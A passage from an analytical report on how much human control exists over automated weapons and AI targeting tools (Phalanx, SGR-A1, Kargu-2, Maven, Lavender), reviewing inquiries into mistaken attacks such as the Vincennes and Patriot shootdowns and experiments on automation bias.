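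The Navy's fact file also does not state who may order automatic mode, after what warning, or for how long. It seems likely that the captain gives the order, and standing orders presumably cover these details, but neither the fact file nor the brochures confirm this. The same omission matters more for air-defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis, which have a much longer range.

### The SGR-A1 sentry gun

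The SGR-A1 is a stationary machine gun with cameras, intended to guard the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. Samsung Techwin, which is now Hanwha Aerospace, developed it with Korea University after the South Korean government began funding the project in 2003. Its sensors detect people up to about four kilometres away by day and two at night, and it can follow them with a laser rangefinder. It treats anyone who enters the zone as an enemy and prompts them for a spoken access code. If the person doesn't give one, the possible responses are an alarm, rubber bullets or live fire.

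The voice check can clear a South Korean soldier, but it cannot identify an enemy, because a defector from the North would not know the code either. Under the law of war, someone still has to judge whether the person is a lawful target, so it matters a great deal whether a soldier makes the final decision.

Public accounts conflict on whether Samsung Techwin's armed robot can fire on its own. A 2008 study from California Polytechnic State University said the gun could be fired "manually by a soldier or by the robot in fully-automatic (autonomous) mode". In 2010 a Samsung Techwin spokesman, Huh Kwang-hak, replied to an article in Popular Science that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". Several large news outlets have since described the gun as autonomous, but their reports add little evidence unless the reporters saw the gun or its documents themselves.

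Huh was in a position to know, but he spoke for a company that had just had some unwelcome publicity. He denied the capability and not just its use, so he and the study can't both be right about the same gun. They could both be right about different guns. A prototype may have had an automatic mode that engineers removed or locked before the army received its guns, but the two statements are not enough to establish this.

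An operator can override the SGR-A1 and can talk to the person in front of it through a microphone. Neither the study's description nor Huh's denial specifies whether the soldier at the console or a more senior officer may order it to fire, or how many guns that soldier watches. The number of guns in use is also unknown, because the South Korean authorities keep the project highly classified. A built-in recorder stores up to 60 days of footage, so the army could probably reconstruct much of what happened in a shooting, but outsiders could not.

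### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small quadcopter from the Turkish company STM that dives into its target and explodes. In 2021, news stories described it as perhaps the first machine to hunt people in war without a human operator. The stories were all based on a few lines in a 548-page report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), whose investigators were looking for violations of an arms embargo.

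In the spring of 2020, forces of the Government of National Accord in Tripoli, with Turkish help, drove back Khalifa Haftar's troops. The panel wrote that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down convoys and retreating soldiers and "remotely engaged" them. It added that the autonomous systems "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" to an operator.

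The panel listed the Kargu-2 among the transfers that violated the embargo, named Turkey as responsible and gave 27 May 2020 as the date of identification. Its account of the fighting, however, gives no date, place, target or victim for any attack that a drone carried out without an operator. The word "or" in that account leaves open whether a remotely piloted aircraft or a Kargu-2 hit a particular convoy. A weapon that can work without a radio link may still have had one, with an operator watching, every time it attacked.

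Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case on the International Committee of the Red Cross website, reprints an analysis by James Vincent of The Verge, who pointed out most of these gaps at the time. Vincent took the panel to mean that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drones, but in the panel's text the phrase seems to refer to the Pantsir air-defence systems on Haftar's side, which the panel describes as suffering even when their crews switched them to a passive optical mode. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) also concluded that the panel had not said for certain that such systems killed anyone.

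STM's statements don't resolve the matter. The company advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" for use against vehicles and people. After the UN report came out, STM denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Both claims could be true if the software recognises a person and an operator must then confirm the attack. But STM had reason to make the drone sound impressive while selling it, and to sound cautious after the UN connected the drone with a broken embargo, so neither statement deserves much weight without a test of the drone.

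Specialists Vincent interviewed interpreted the report differently. Zachary Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that machine learning chose the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 could work that way but did not accept that anyone knew it had, and noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting. Wreckage would not help much to settle the question because, Kallenborn said, a Kargu-2 under autonomous control looks exactly like one a person is flying. An investigator would need the drone's software settings, a log, or testimony from whoever launched it.

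The panel reported that every military decision on Haftar's side had to go to the top for clearance, whereas the Tripoli forces, with Turkish advisers, could respond faster. It didn't identify who could launch a Kargu-2 or choose its targets, or whether that person was Libyan or Turkish. Even a drone that searched for targets on its own needed someone to launch it and choose where, and that person would have authorised in advance whatever it hit.

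### Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance

Ukrainian pilots steer many of their attack drones by watching live video from the drone's camera. Enemy jamming can cut the radio link shortly before impact, and the drone then usually misses. Terminal guidance software steers the drone over this last stretch. The pilot finds a vehicle, decides to attack it and marks it on the screen. The software then tracks the marked shape between video frames and guides the drone into it, even if the link is lost.

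The pilot finds and classifies the target and orders the attack, and the software then tracks the target and steers the drone. Lundgren and Wood find this division of labour much less troubling than its reverse. Under the US directive, such a drone would normally be semi-autonomous, because a person has selected the particular vehicle to attack.

If the link to the drone drops, the pilot can no longer stop the attack. A drone flying at 90 kilometres an hour that loses its link 500 metres from the target still has 20 seconds to fly. If a timber lorry pulls in front of the marked vehicle in that time and the software starts following the lorry, the pilot can't correct it and may not find out. A commander can reduce this risk by having pilots mark targets later or avoid roads with civilian traffic, but both precautions mean fewer successful attacks.

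The Ukrainian developers say that people keep control of lethal targeting, which is consistent with how terminal guidance works. Their assurance doesn't establish whether a pilot needs a superior's permission to attack each vehicle or works under a general order to attack anything military in a given area. It also doesn't show how often the software follows the wrong object.

There is little public evidence of how far autonomy had advanced by late 2026. Kateryna Bondar, a former Ukrainian adviser now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, said at a webinar that technology for drones that need little or no human intervention has not yet lived up to its promise, according to Defense Daily. She described it as part of a race between the two sides over radio communications. The Defense Daily report is undated and the technology changes quickly,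 so her judgement is only a rough guide to the situation at the end of the year. Military Times reported that, at the congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn cited Ukraine as a place where AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes, though this describes people making decisions faster rather than drones making them alone.

The New York Times headline about a drone guided entirely by AI could describe either a drone whose pilot had already chosen the target or one that had searched for a target by itself. The safest reading of these accounts is that software now completes attacks that people begin. Drones that pick their own targets may well have flown in this war, but the accounts do not establish that such drones are used routinely.

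### The Maven Smart System

Maven is a decision-support system that US commands use to find targets and plan strikes. It has no weapons of its own. It grew out of a Pentagon project that began in 2017, and its main software supplier is the data company Palantir. The fullest public description is CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, which draws on Pentagon demonstrations, interviews and unpublished Palantir documents.

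Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around possible targets in live video. When a user selects one, the software proposes a ranked list of aircraft or other weapons that could strike it. The user can compare the time to strike, distance and fuel for each, then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result. A language model, which until now has been Anthropic's Claude, answers questions in ordinary English and looks for patterns across thousands of detections.

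Maven saves a lot of labour. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. With fewer people handling a target, fewer might notice that something is wrong with it. That number may not have fallen much, though, since staff used to spend about 97% of their time just collecting the data, according to Drew Cukor, the project's founding director. CSIS believes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of analytical rigour, but gives no error rates for either cell.

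In the demonstrations, "orders the strike" means that there is a button that sends a strike order onward when clicked. CSIS estimates from Palantir's claims about growth that Maven has roughly 80,000 users, and the US military has certainly not given all of them authority to attack. Some may not see the button, and others may click it only after a general has approved the strike. CSIS does not specify which office approves strikes or whether the software checks the user's rank.

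Maven's largest reported use began on 28 February 2026, when the United States attacked Iran. The president ordered the campaign, according to CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury*. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Several media accounts say a school in Minab was among the targets struck. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures reported by Al-Monitor (2026). By 9 April, the total had passed 13,000, according to CENTCOM numbers in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

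Striking a thousand targets in a day is a good reason to ask how long each review took, but the pace alone doesn't establish the answer. Although the number equals the hypothetical reviewer's workload, comparing it with the work of a single reviewer would be misleading, because planners can prepare target lists months before a war and many cells can work at once.

Officials have confirmed less about Maven's part in the Iran campaign than many articles suggest. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, said that AI tools had cut work from hours or days to seconds, but DefenseScoop noted that he did not name any system. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* reports that CENTCOM's fact sheets on the campaign don't list Maven either, though they mention "special capabilities we can't list here!" It also quotes the Washington Post's sources, who said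 that Maven had suggested hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites senior US officials as saying that Maven also helped choose the weapons. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how Maven had performed.

Officials have publicly confirmed the use of AI, but the details of Maven's role come mostly from officials who spoke anonymously. Their accounts agree with each other and with what the software can do in demonstrations, so it is very likely that Maven was used, though the accounts don't connect it to any particular strike.

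Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions about what to shoot and when. Because he was the officer in charge of the campaign, his statement is strong evidence that this was the rule. It leaves open which humans he meant, what they saw besides the recommendation, how long they had to decide, and how many recommendations they rejected.

### Lavender and Gospel

The Israeli army has used two programs in Gaza, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, which differ mainly in the targets they look for. IEMed (2025) describes Gospel as a tool for profiling fixed targets such as buildings, and Lavender as one for profiling people. Neither program fires weapons. Accounts of how the two connect vary. The Jerusalem Post, relaying the Washington Post, describes Gospel as an umbrella system that takes in estimates from other algorithms and lets analysts query them.

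Lavender gives each person a score for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks it uses positive-unlabelled learning. In this method, the program starts with people the army already suspects, finds what they have in common, and searches for the same traits in a much larger population that nobody has sorted into fighters and civilians. People familiar with the system told the Washington Post that a score could rise because someone shared a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phone numbers. Civilians also change phones and addresses often during a war.

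Human Rights Watch reports that officers set the cut-off score above which a person becomes a target. If, for example, one in ten people scoring above 80 were a civilian, lowering the cut-off from 80 to 60 would make the list much longer and might raise the proportion of civilians on it to three in ten. The officer who lowers the cut-off influences more strikes than any analyst who later reviews the names, but none of the accounts gives that officer's rank.

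The best-known account of the reviews is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call that drew on six anonymous intelligence officers who had served in the war. They said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the early weeks officers could adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One source said he had normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

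The officers also said that the army knew Lavender was wrong in roughly 10% of cases. According to Ynet, which relayed the Guardian's reporting, the figure came from an intelligence unit that checked a random sample and found 90% accuracy. If the rate held for the whole list of 37,000 people, about 3,700 were listed wrongly. It is unclear how many people on the list the army attacked, so this figure is not a count of deaths. The error rate depends on the cut-off at the time of the sample and on what the unit counted as an error.

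Checking only a person's sex would do little to reduce these errors. The check can catch women marked by mistake, but it passes every civilian man the program marked. Suppose 100 of 1,000 names are wrong, and 20 of those are women. The reviewer would reject those 20 and approve the other 980, of which 80, or about 8%, would still be wrong.

The army rejected the story the same day, saying that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" (The Washington Times, 2024). In a reply to the Guardian, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) published a longer account in June 2024 and last updated it in October 2026. According to this account, an analyst identifies a target after independently examining the tool's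 suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The army must also individually assess the expected civilian harm before each strike. An intelligence official quoted by NZ Herald likewise said that an officer must sign off on the recommendations.

This is good evidence of the army's written procedure, and much more detailed than anything the Pentagon has published about Maven's role in Iran. It gives no review times or error rate. It also describes the regulations "in force", whereas Abraham's witnesses described the first weeks of the war in late 2023. A rule that applied to analysts in October 2026 may have applied all along, or the army may have suspended or tightened it in between.

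In both accounts a person approves strikes, so the two sides disagree less about formal authority than the headlines suggested. They disagree about whether that person exercised effective control, and also about who that person was. Abraham's witnesses worked in intelligence, and one described himself as authorising bombings, while the army insists that intelligence officers never decide on strikes. If the army is right, the 20 seconds were only the intelligence check, and a commander looked at the case afterwards, though nobody has said for how long.

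Independent research supports part of the witnesses' account. Human Rights Watch found a presentation from February 2023, before the war, in which the head of AI at the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" and said that the army had first used it in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The officer was not responding to an accusation, and his description is hard to reconcile with calling the tool "simply a database". In November 2023, the army acknowledged using "automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an interview with Abraham in the AI Incident Database.

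None of this confirms the 20-second figure. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the army used the tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that nobody can fully verify the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to outsiders. There is good evidence that a scoring program exists and that the rules require a person's approval. The evidence about the quality of the reviews comes from a handful of witnesses, whose testimony is specific and plausible but who can't speak for every unit.

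### The six cases compared

"Not stated" in the table means that the public accounts discussed here leave the point open. A secret order may well settle it.

| System | Functions it performs | Who authorises force, by public accounts | Who gives that account | Not stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Search, tracking, firing and damage check in automatic mode | The crew, by switching on a mode | US Navy and manufacturers, who describe functions and controls | Which officer may order automatic mode, when, and for how long |
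| SGR-A1 | Detection, tracking and voice check; accounts conflict on firing | Not stated | A university study and the maker, who contradict each other on firing | Who may order fire; whether guns in service can fire alone |
| Kargu-2 in Libya | Flight to the target; possibly choice of target | Not stated | UN investigators describe its programming; the maker denies autonomous strikes | Whether any drone attacked without an operator; who launched it |
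| Ukrainian drones with terminal guidance | Tracking and steering after a pilot marks the target | The pilot | Developers, through the press | What orders the pilot works under; how often the software hits something else |
| Maven | Data fusion, detection, ranking of targets and weapons | The president for the campaign; "humans" for each target | CENTCOM and its commander | Which office approves strikes; review time; error rate; refusals |
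| Lavender and Gospel | Scoring people; suggesting buildings | An operational commander, or intelligence officers after about 20 seconds | The army for the first, anonymous officers for the second | The commander's review time; an official error rate; who set the cut-off |

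## Investigations of mistaken attacks

Official inquiries can often establish what manufacturers and armed forces do not state, such as who approved an attack and how long that person had to decide. Investigators can order a crew to testify, collect the system's recordings and compare the two, but they seldom do so unless something has gone badly wrong.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contains the report by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, and his superiors' comments on it. The report is unusually precise because the ship's computers had recorded the aircraft's position, altitude and transponder signals second by second.

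The Vincennes carried Aegis, which links a ship's radar, computers and missiles. Crews can choose how much of an engagement Aegis automates. At one extreme, operators assign and fire each missile. At the other, the system launches at any track that meets criteria the crew has entered, unless someone stops it. On 3 July people took the decisive steps. An officer confirmed the order to engage, an operator pressed a button marked "firing authorize", and Captain Will Rogers turned the firing key.

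The crew of the USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack before they shot down Iran Air Flight 655. The ship was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats, and Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the air force. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the US frigate Stark by mistake. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf had radioed 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners.

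Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late on its usual route to Dubai, which took it towards the ship. The table gives times in GMT and distances in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each).

| Time | What the ship's computers recorded | What the crew reported or did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track 47 miles away, with a civilian transponder code | Marked it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | Civilian code only; about 6,000 feet and climbing | Reported a military code and a possible F-14 |
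| 06:51 | 7,000 feet and climbing | Told the task force it would fire at 20 miles; one officer called out "possible" commercial aircraft |
| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet and climbing | Rogers held fire at 20 miles |
| 06:53 | 11,000 to 12,000 feet and climbing | Reported that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54 | Nearly 13,000 feet and climbing | Rogers fired two missiles at a range of 10 miles |

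The military code was probably a real signal from another aircraft. The identification supervisor had selected the airliner on his screen as it left the airport, but the zone from which his equipment accepted transponder replies stayed near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there may have replied. The main computer never linked that code to the airliner. But the supervisor announced an F-14, and another operator added that mistaken label to the large screen in the command centre, where it remained.

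The reported descent is harder to explain. A petty officer kept reporting a falling altitude although his own console would have shown a rising one. Rogers's air-defence adviser had the same figures in front of him but passed on the reports without checking them. Two Navy medical specialists suggested that the petty officer was so sure of an attack that his mind rejected information that didn't fit. Fogarty also thought the petty officer might have confused altitude with range, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. The large screens could not display altitude.

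Several crew members remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet around the time of the launch or the impact. Fogarty matched one supervisor's figure to the recording and found that the airliner had passed 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit it, as it fell towards the sea. Several witnesses agreed that the airliner had been descending before it was hit, and investigators needed the recording to show that it had not.

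Rogers learned of the possible threat about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire. He had the right to defend his ship, but he also asked the task force commander, Rear Admiral Anthony Less, for his agreement. Less agreed on the condition that the ship warn the aircraft first. Less could have refused, but he could not check the identification because his flagship in Bahrain had no usable live data link. On the frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, two men tracking the same aircraft thought it was a civilian flight, but their tactical action officer did not recall hearing them say so.

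Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's computers. He recommended no punishment because he considered Rogers's decision prudent given what Rogers had been told. His superiors disagreed about how much the false reports of a descent had contributed. General George Crist of Central Command thought the last report "may have been pivotal" and censured the adviser by letter. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that altitude had been decisive, and placed the principal blame on Iran for letting an airliner take off toward a gunfight. The defense secretary had the letter withdrawn. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, he also planned to change the displays and to give Aegis operators psychological tests.

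The tapes didn't record what Rogers and his adviser did at their own consoles, and Fogarty had no access to the airliner's flight recorders. The public version of the report also omits most of the rules of engagement. The section on the ship's combat systems doctrine has a heading but no text, although Fogarty's technical experts had examined which doctrine the crew had entered.

Even so, the report is much more reliable than the Pentagon's first statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster* reports that a spokesman backed away from the claim that the airliner had been as much as five miles outside its corridor. Fogarty placed it inside the corridor, a little over three miles from the centre line. The ship's radio warnings had described the ship as "operating in international waters", but in 1992 Crowe acknowledged on American television that it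 had been in Iranian waters.

### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, the computer recommends a target and an operator orders the launch. In automatic mode, the system launches by itself unless an operator stops it. Crews have generally reserved automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which leave them very little time to respond. An aircraft that the computer mistakes for a ballistic missile can therefore receive less human review.

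In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both men on board. The UK Ministry of Defence published its board of inquiry's findings in 2004. The board found that the battery's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria for that class were broad because they covered many missiles that other countries might use, as well as those Iraq was thought to have. The battery queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer, most likely because the transponder had failed.

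The crew believed a missile was coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide. The rules let them fire in self-defence, and they did. The board pointed out that the crew's training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it.

The board also listed the battery's "autonomous" operation as a contributing factor, meaning that the battery was working without its normal link to headquarters because its communications equipment had not arrived. The crew had only their own radar picture, and a headquarters with a wider view might have recognised the Tornado.

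On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down another aircraft, a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had reported a nonexistent ballistic missile. In *Army of None* (2018), the defence analyst Paul Scharre writes that a command post told the battery to ready its launchers but did not tell it to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. On this account, the officers thought they could still decide whether to fire, but whoever set the battery to automatic mode had already made that decision.

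In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a short summary of its review of the Patriot. It described the system's operation as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. That approach suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft, which flew about 41,000 sorties. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to kill someone. At one error per million observations, two million observations would produce two false targets. The board wanted operators to be more involved and have more control, which would require new software, displays and training.

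### Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020, Iran's Revolutionary Guard shot down Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 a few minutes after it took off from Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. A few hours earlier, Iran had fired missiles at bases housing US troops in Iraq. Iran denied responsibility for the crash for three days before admitting it.

In its final report, published in March 2021, Iran's civil aviation authority said that the crew of a mobile air-defence unit had failed to realign the system with north after changing position, which put its bearings out by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to a command centre, but the message didn't get through. Procedure required him to wait for approval, but he decided the target was hostile and fired less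 than a minute after detecting it. He fired a second missile about half a minute later.

On this account, a person rather than software decided to fire. The radar was tracking a real aircraft, and people had caused the error in its bearing. The command centre had the authority to approve or refuse the launch, but the operator had the means to carry it out. A launcher that needed an electronic release from the command centre would have prevented this attack, but it could not have fired at a real threat while the link was down.

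Iran was investigating its own forces, and blaming the decisive failure on one operator is convenient for his superiors. Ukraine and Canada, many of whose citizens and residents were on board, rejected the report as inadequate. A Canadian forensic team reported in June 2021 that it had found no evidence of a premeditated attack, but it also blamed senior Iranian officials, partly for leaving the airspace open to airliners. The operator's unanswered call is therefore part of Iran's own account, which outsiders have had little chance to test.

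### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab. The fullest account of the American inquiry comes from unnamed officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds.

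The officials traced the mistake back many years. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. Satellite images show that it had its own walls and entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings by 2018. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database. The site was therefore entered as a Revolutionary Guard facility in Maven, the software that US commands use to find and rank targets. It then appeared among the recommended targets for the first day.

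The officials said the order for an overwhelming first assault left little time to finalise targets. Using Maven, staff did much of the preparation in minutes rather than hours. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Nobody from a civilian-harm team reviewed the site, although it is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

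The officials also said that some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It was not clear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-check the intelligence behind a target. The new functions show that such a check was possible, but not that the earlier version had malfunctioned.

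No published official finding attributes a role in the strike to AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* both list reliance on AI among the causes, but both credit Bloomberg's reporting, so they don't independently confirm it. Even if the officials described the inquiry correctly, they were talking about what staff expected of Maven, and did not say that it had misidentified the school or chosen it without human approval. In a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets", but this was a general statement, not a finding about Minab.

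The Pentagon has moved slowly. Stewart and Ali, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, reported within days that military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible but had reached no final conclusion. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) describes the formal investigation that followed, led by a general from outside Central Command. By September, according to officials, the report had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times reported that Hegseth's advisers then told staff they intended to withhold it until after the November elections. The Pentagon maintained that the investigation was still going on. News coverage from 5 November to early December mentions no release.

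The House defence bill would give the Pentagon 30 days after completing the report to send it to the House Armed Services Committee. The 30 days would not start until the Pentagon accepted that the report was complete. The Senate's draft is also meant to force the report's release.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had carried out the strike and committed a war crime. It concluded that US forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that this "went beyond negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times. The mission's report isn't binding. Press accounts of its finding on Minab mention the failure to verify but no role for AI.

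The number of deaths is also disputed. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet relaying Iranian state television, reports in *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026) that Iran counts 168 dead, including 123 children aged seven to twelve. Earlier Iranian statements ranged from 150 students to 180 dead in all. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, while Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* reports 155 children and staff. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the regime had confirmed any figure, and the US government had not confirmed one either. The later accounts agree fairly closely on the number of children, but they may share an Iranian source.

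The timing of the strikes is uncertain. A photo caption published by Fox News mentions two reported strikes about 40 minutes apart. A weapons specialist who examined images for Stewart and Ali thought several munitions had hit the school and the neighbouring compound at almost the same time. If the strikes were about 40 minutes apart, someone might have had time to see the result of the first and call off the second.

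### Wrong outputs and effective control

| Case | Was the machine's output wrong? | Did the person with authority have effective control? |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Not on altitude; a separate readout misled the supervisor about identity | In part. Rogers could refuse, but he had false reports and very little time |
| Tornado | Yes, it classified an aircraft as a missile | Weakly. The crew could hold fire, but had about a minute and no wider picture |
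| F/A-18 | Yes, it reported a missile that did not exist | No, on Scharre's account, since the launch followed without a separate order |
| Flight 752 | Yes on direction, because the crew had not realigned the system | No, on Iran's account, since the command centre never received the request |
| Minab | Not established; the target data were reportedly out of date | Not established; the Pentagon has not publicly identified who approved the target |

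The Vincennes and Tornado incidents suggest opposite advice about trusting machines. Rogers might have held fire if he had relied more on the recorded altitude, while the Patriot crew would have done better to doubt the computer's classification. The Tornado incident fits the usual idea of automation bias, but on the Vincennes people believed each other over the machine. An independent check might have helped both crews. The adviser on the Vincennes could have looked at his own console, but the Patriot crew lacked the link to headquarters that they needed for a check.

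Extra time would have helped more in some cases than in others. With another minute, the computer might have reclassified the Tornado. At Minab, if the officials are right, the misleading entry had been in the database for years, and a reviewer without recent imagery or the 2019 analyst's note would still have seen a military facility after an hour.

Investigators also know how each case ended. Fogarty's team knew which of the many tracks on the screens was the airliner, and could review its seven-minute flight second by second. Crowe warned against judging the captain without understanding the pressure in the command centre. The warning is fair, although Crowe was also defending the Navy against blame.

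A published report may still omit the most important information. The US Army's review of an Iranian drone attack that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait in March 2026 is nearly 400 pages long, but more than 50 of those pages are blank. The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the review's favourable conclusion conflicts with some of the soldiers' sworn statements. That attack was not a mistake by US forces, but the review suggests that the Minab report, if the Pentagon releases it, may not identify who approved the target.

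Five shootdowns and strikes cannot show how often human review fails, because investigators chose them for their outcome. The day before the Vincennes fired, another US ship, the Halsey, warned away a potentially threatening Iranian F-14. Crowe's comments cover that encounter in one sentence, and nobody reconstructed what the Halsey's crew saw on their screens or why they held fire.

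## Experiments on people who review machine recommendations

Experiments, unlike inquiries, can measure how often reviewers catch a mistake. Researchers decide beforehand which recommendations are wrong, show them to many people and count how often people notice. This gives an estimate of d in the review formula, the chance that a reviewer rejects a wrong recommendation. But the experiments are less realistic than actual operations, because most participants are students or members of the public and nobody dies if they make a mistake.

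### Choosing a missile

In the early 2000s the US Navy was designing a Tomahawk cruise missile that operators could redirect in flight. A single strike might involve 128 missiles, and when a new target appeared, an operator would have to pick one to divert. In *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, Cummings and Guerlain tested whether software should recommend which missile to divert.

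Engineering undergraduates received about an hour and a half of training, and the 64 who passed a quiz took part. Each student made two decisions from a printed table of missiles, targets and the time left to redirect each missile. For one of the decisions, the table also used circles to show an algorithm's ranking of the candidate missiles. Half of the students had received intelligence that the algorithm could not take into account, which made its ranking wrong.

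The ranking made students significantly faster, whether it was right or wrong. Overall, it had no significant effect on how often they chose the correct missile. But students with a wrong ranking made more mistakes than students with a correct one (p = 0.024, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in forty).

Each student used the ranking only once, on paper. The extra intelligence may also have made the problem harder on its own, and Cummings and Guerlain don't report how students did with that intelligence but without the ranking. They acknowledge that their test doesn't establish cause and effect, but they decided to leave recommendations out of the next prototype because of its results. The software would find the missiles that could reach the target, and the operator would choose among them unaided.

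They also cite an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) on pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. Pilots given accurate advice did better than pilots given none, and pilots given wrong advice did worse. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a display should present information without advice unless the advice is perfectly reliable. Taken literally, this would rule out almost all advice, including much that does more good than harm. If correct advice raised accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowered it by 30 (invented figures), advice would improve average accuracy as long as less than a quarter of it was wrong. A designer who cares more about some mistakes than others would want a lower limit.

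### Friend or enemy aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023; journal version 2024) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's military aircraft from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they classified ten more aircraft that were partly hidden, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing or was still in testing, and whether its advice was correct.

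Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. How often they switched after AI advice varied with their background in AI, which Horowitz and Kahn measured with questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. In their statistical model, people with the least background switched 20% of the time, those with somewhat more 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who got every practice round wrong also switched more often after AI advice (more than 25% of the time) than those with a perfect practice score (18%).

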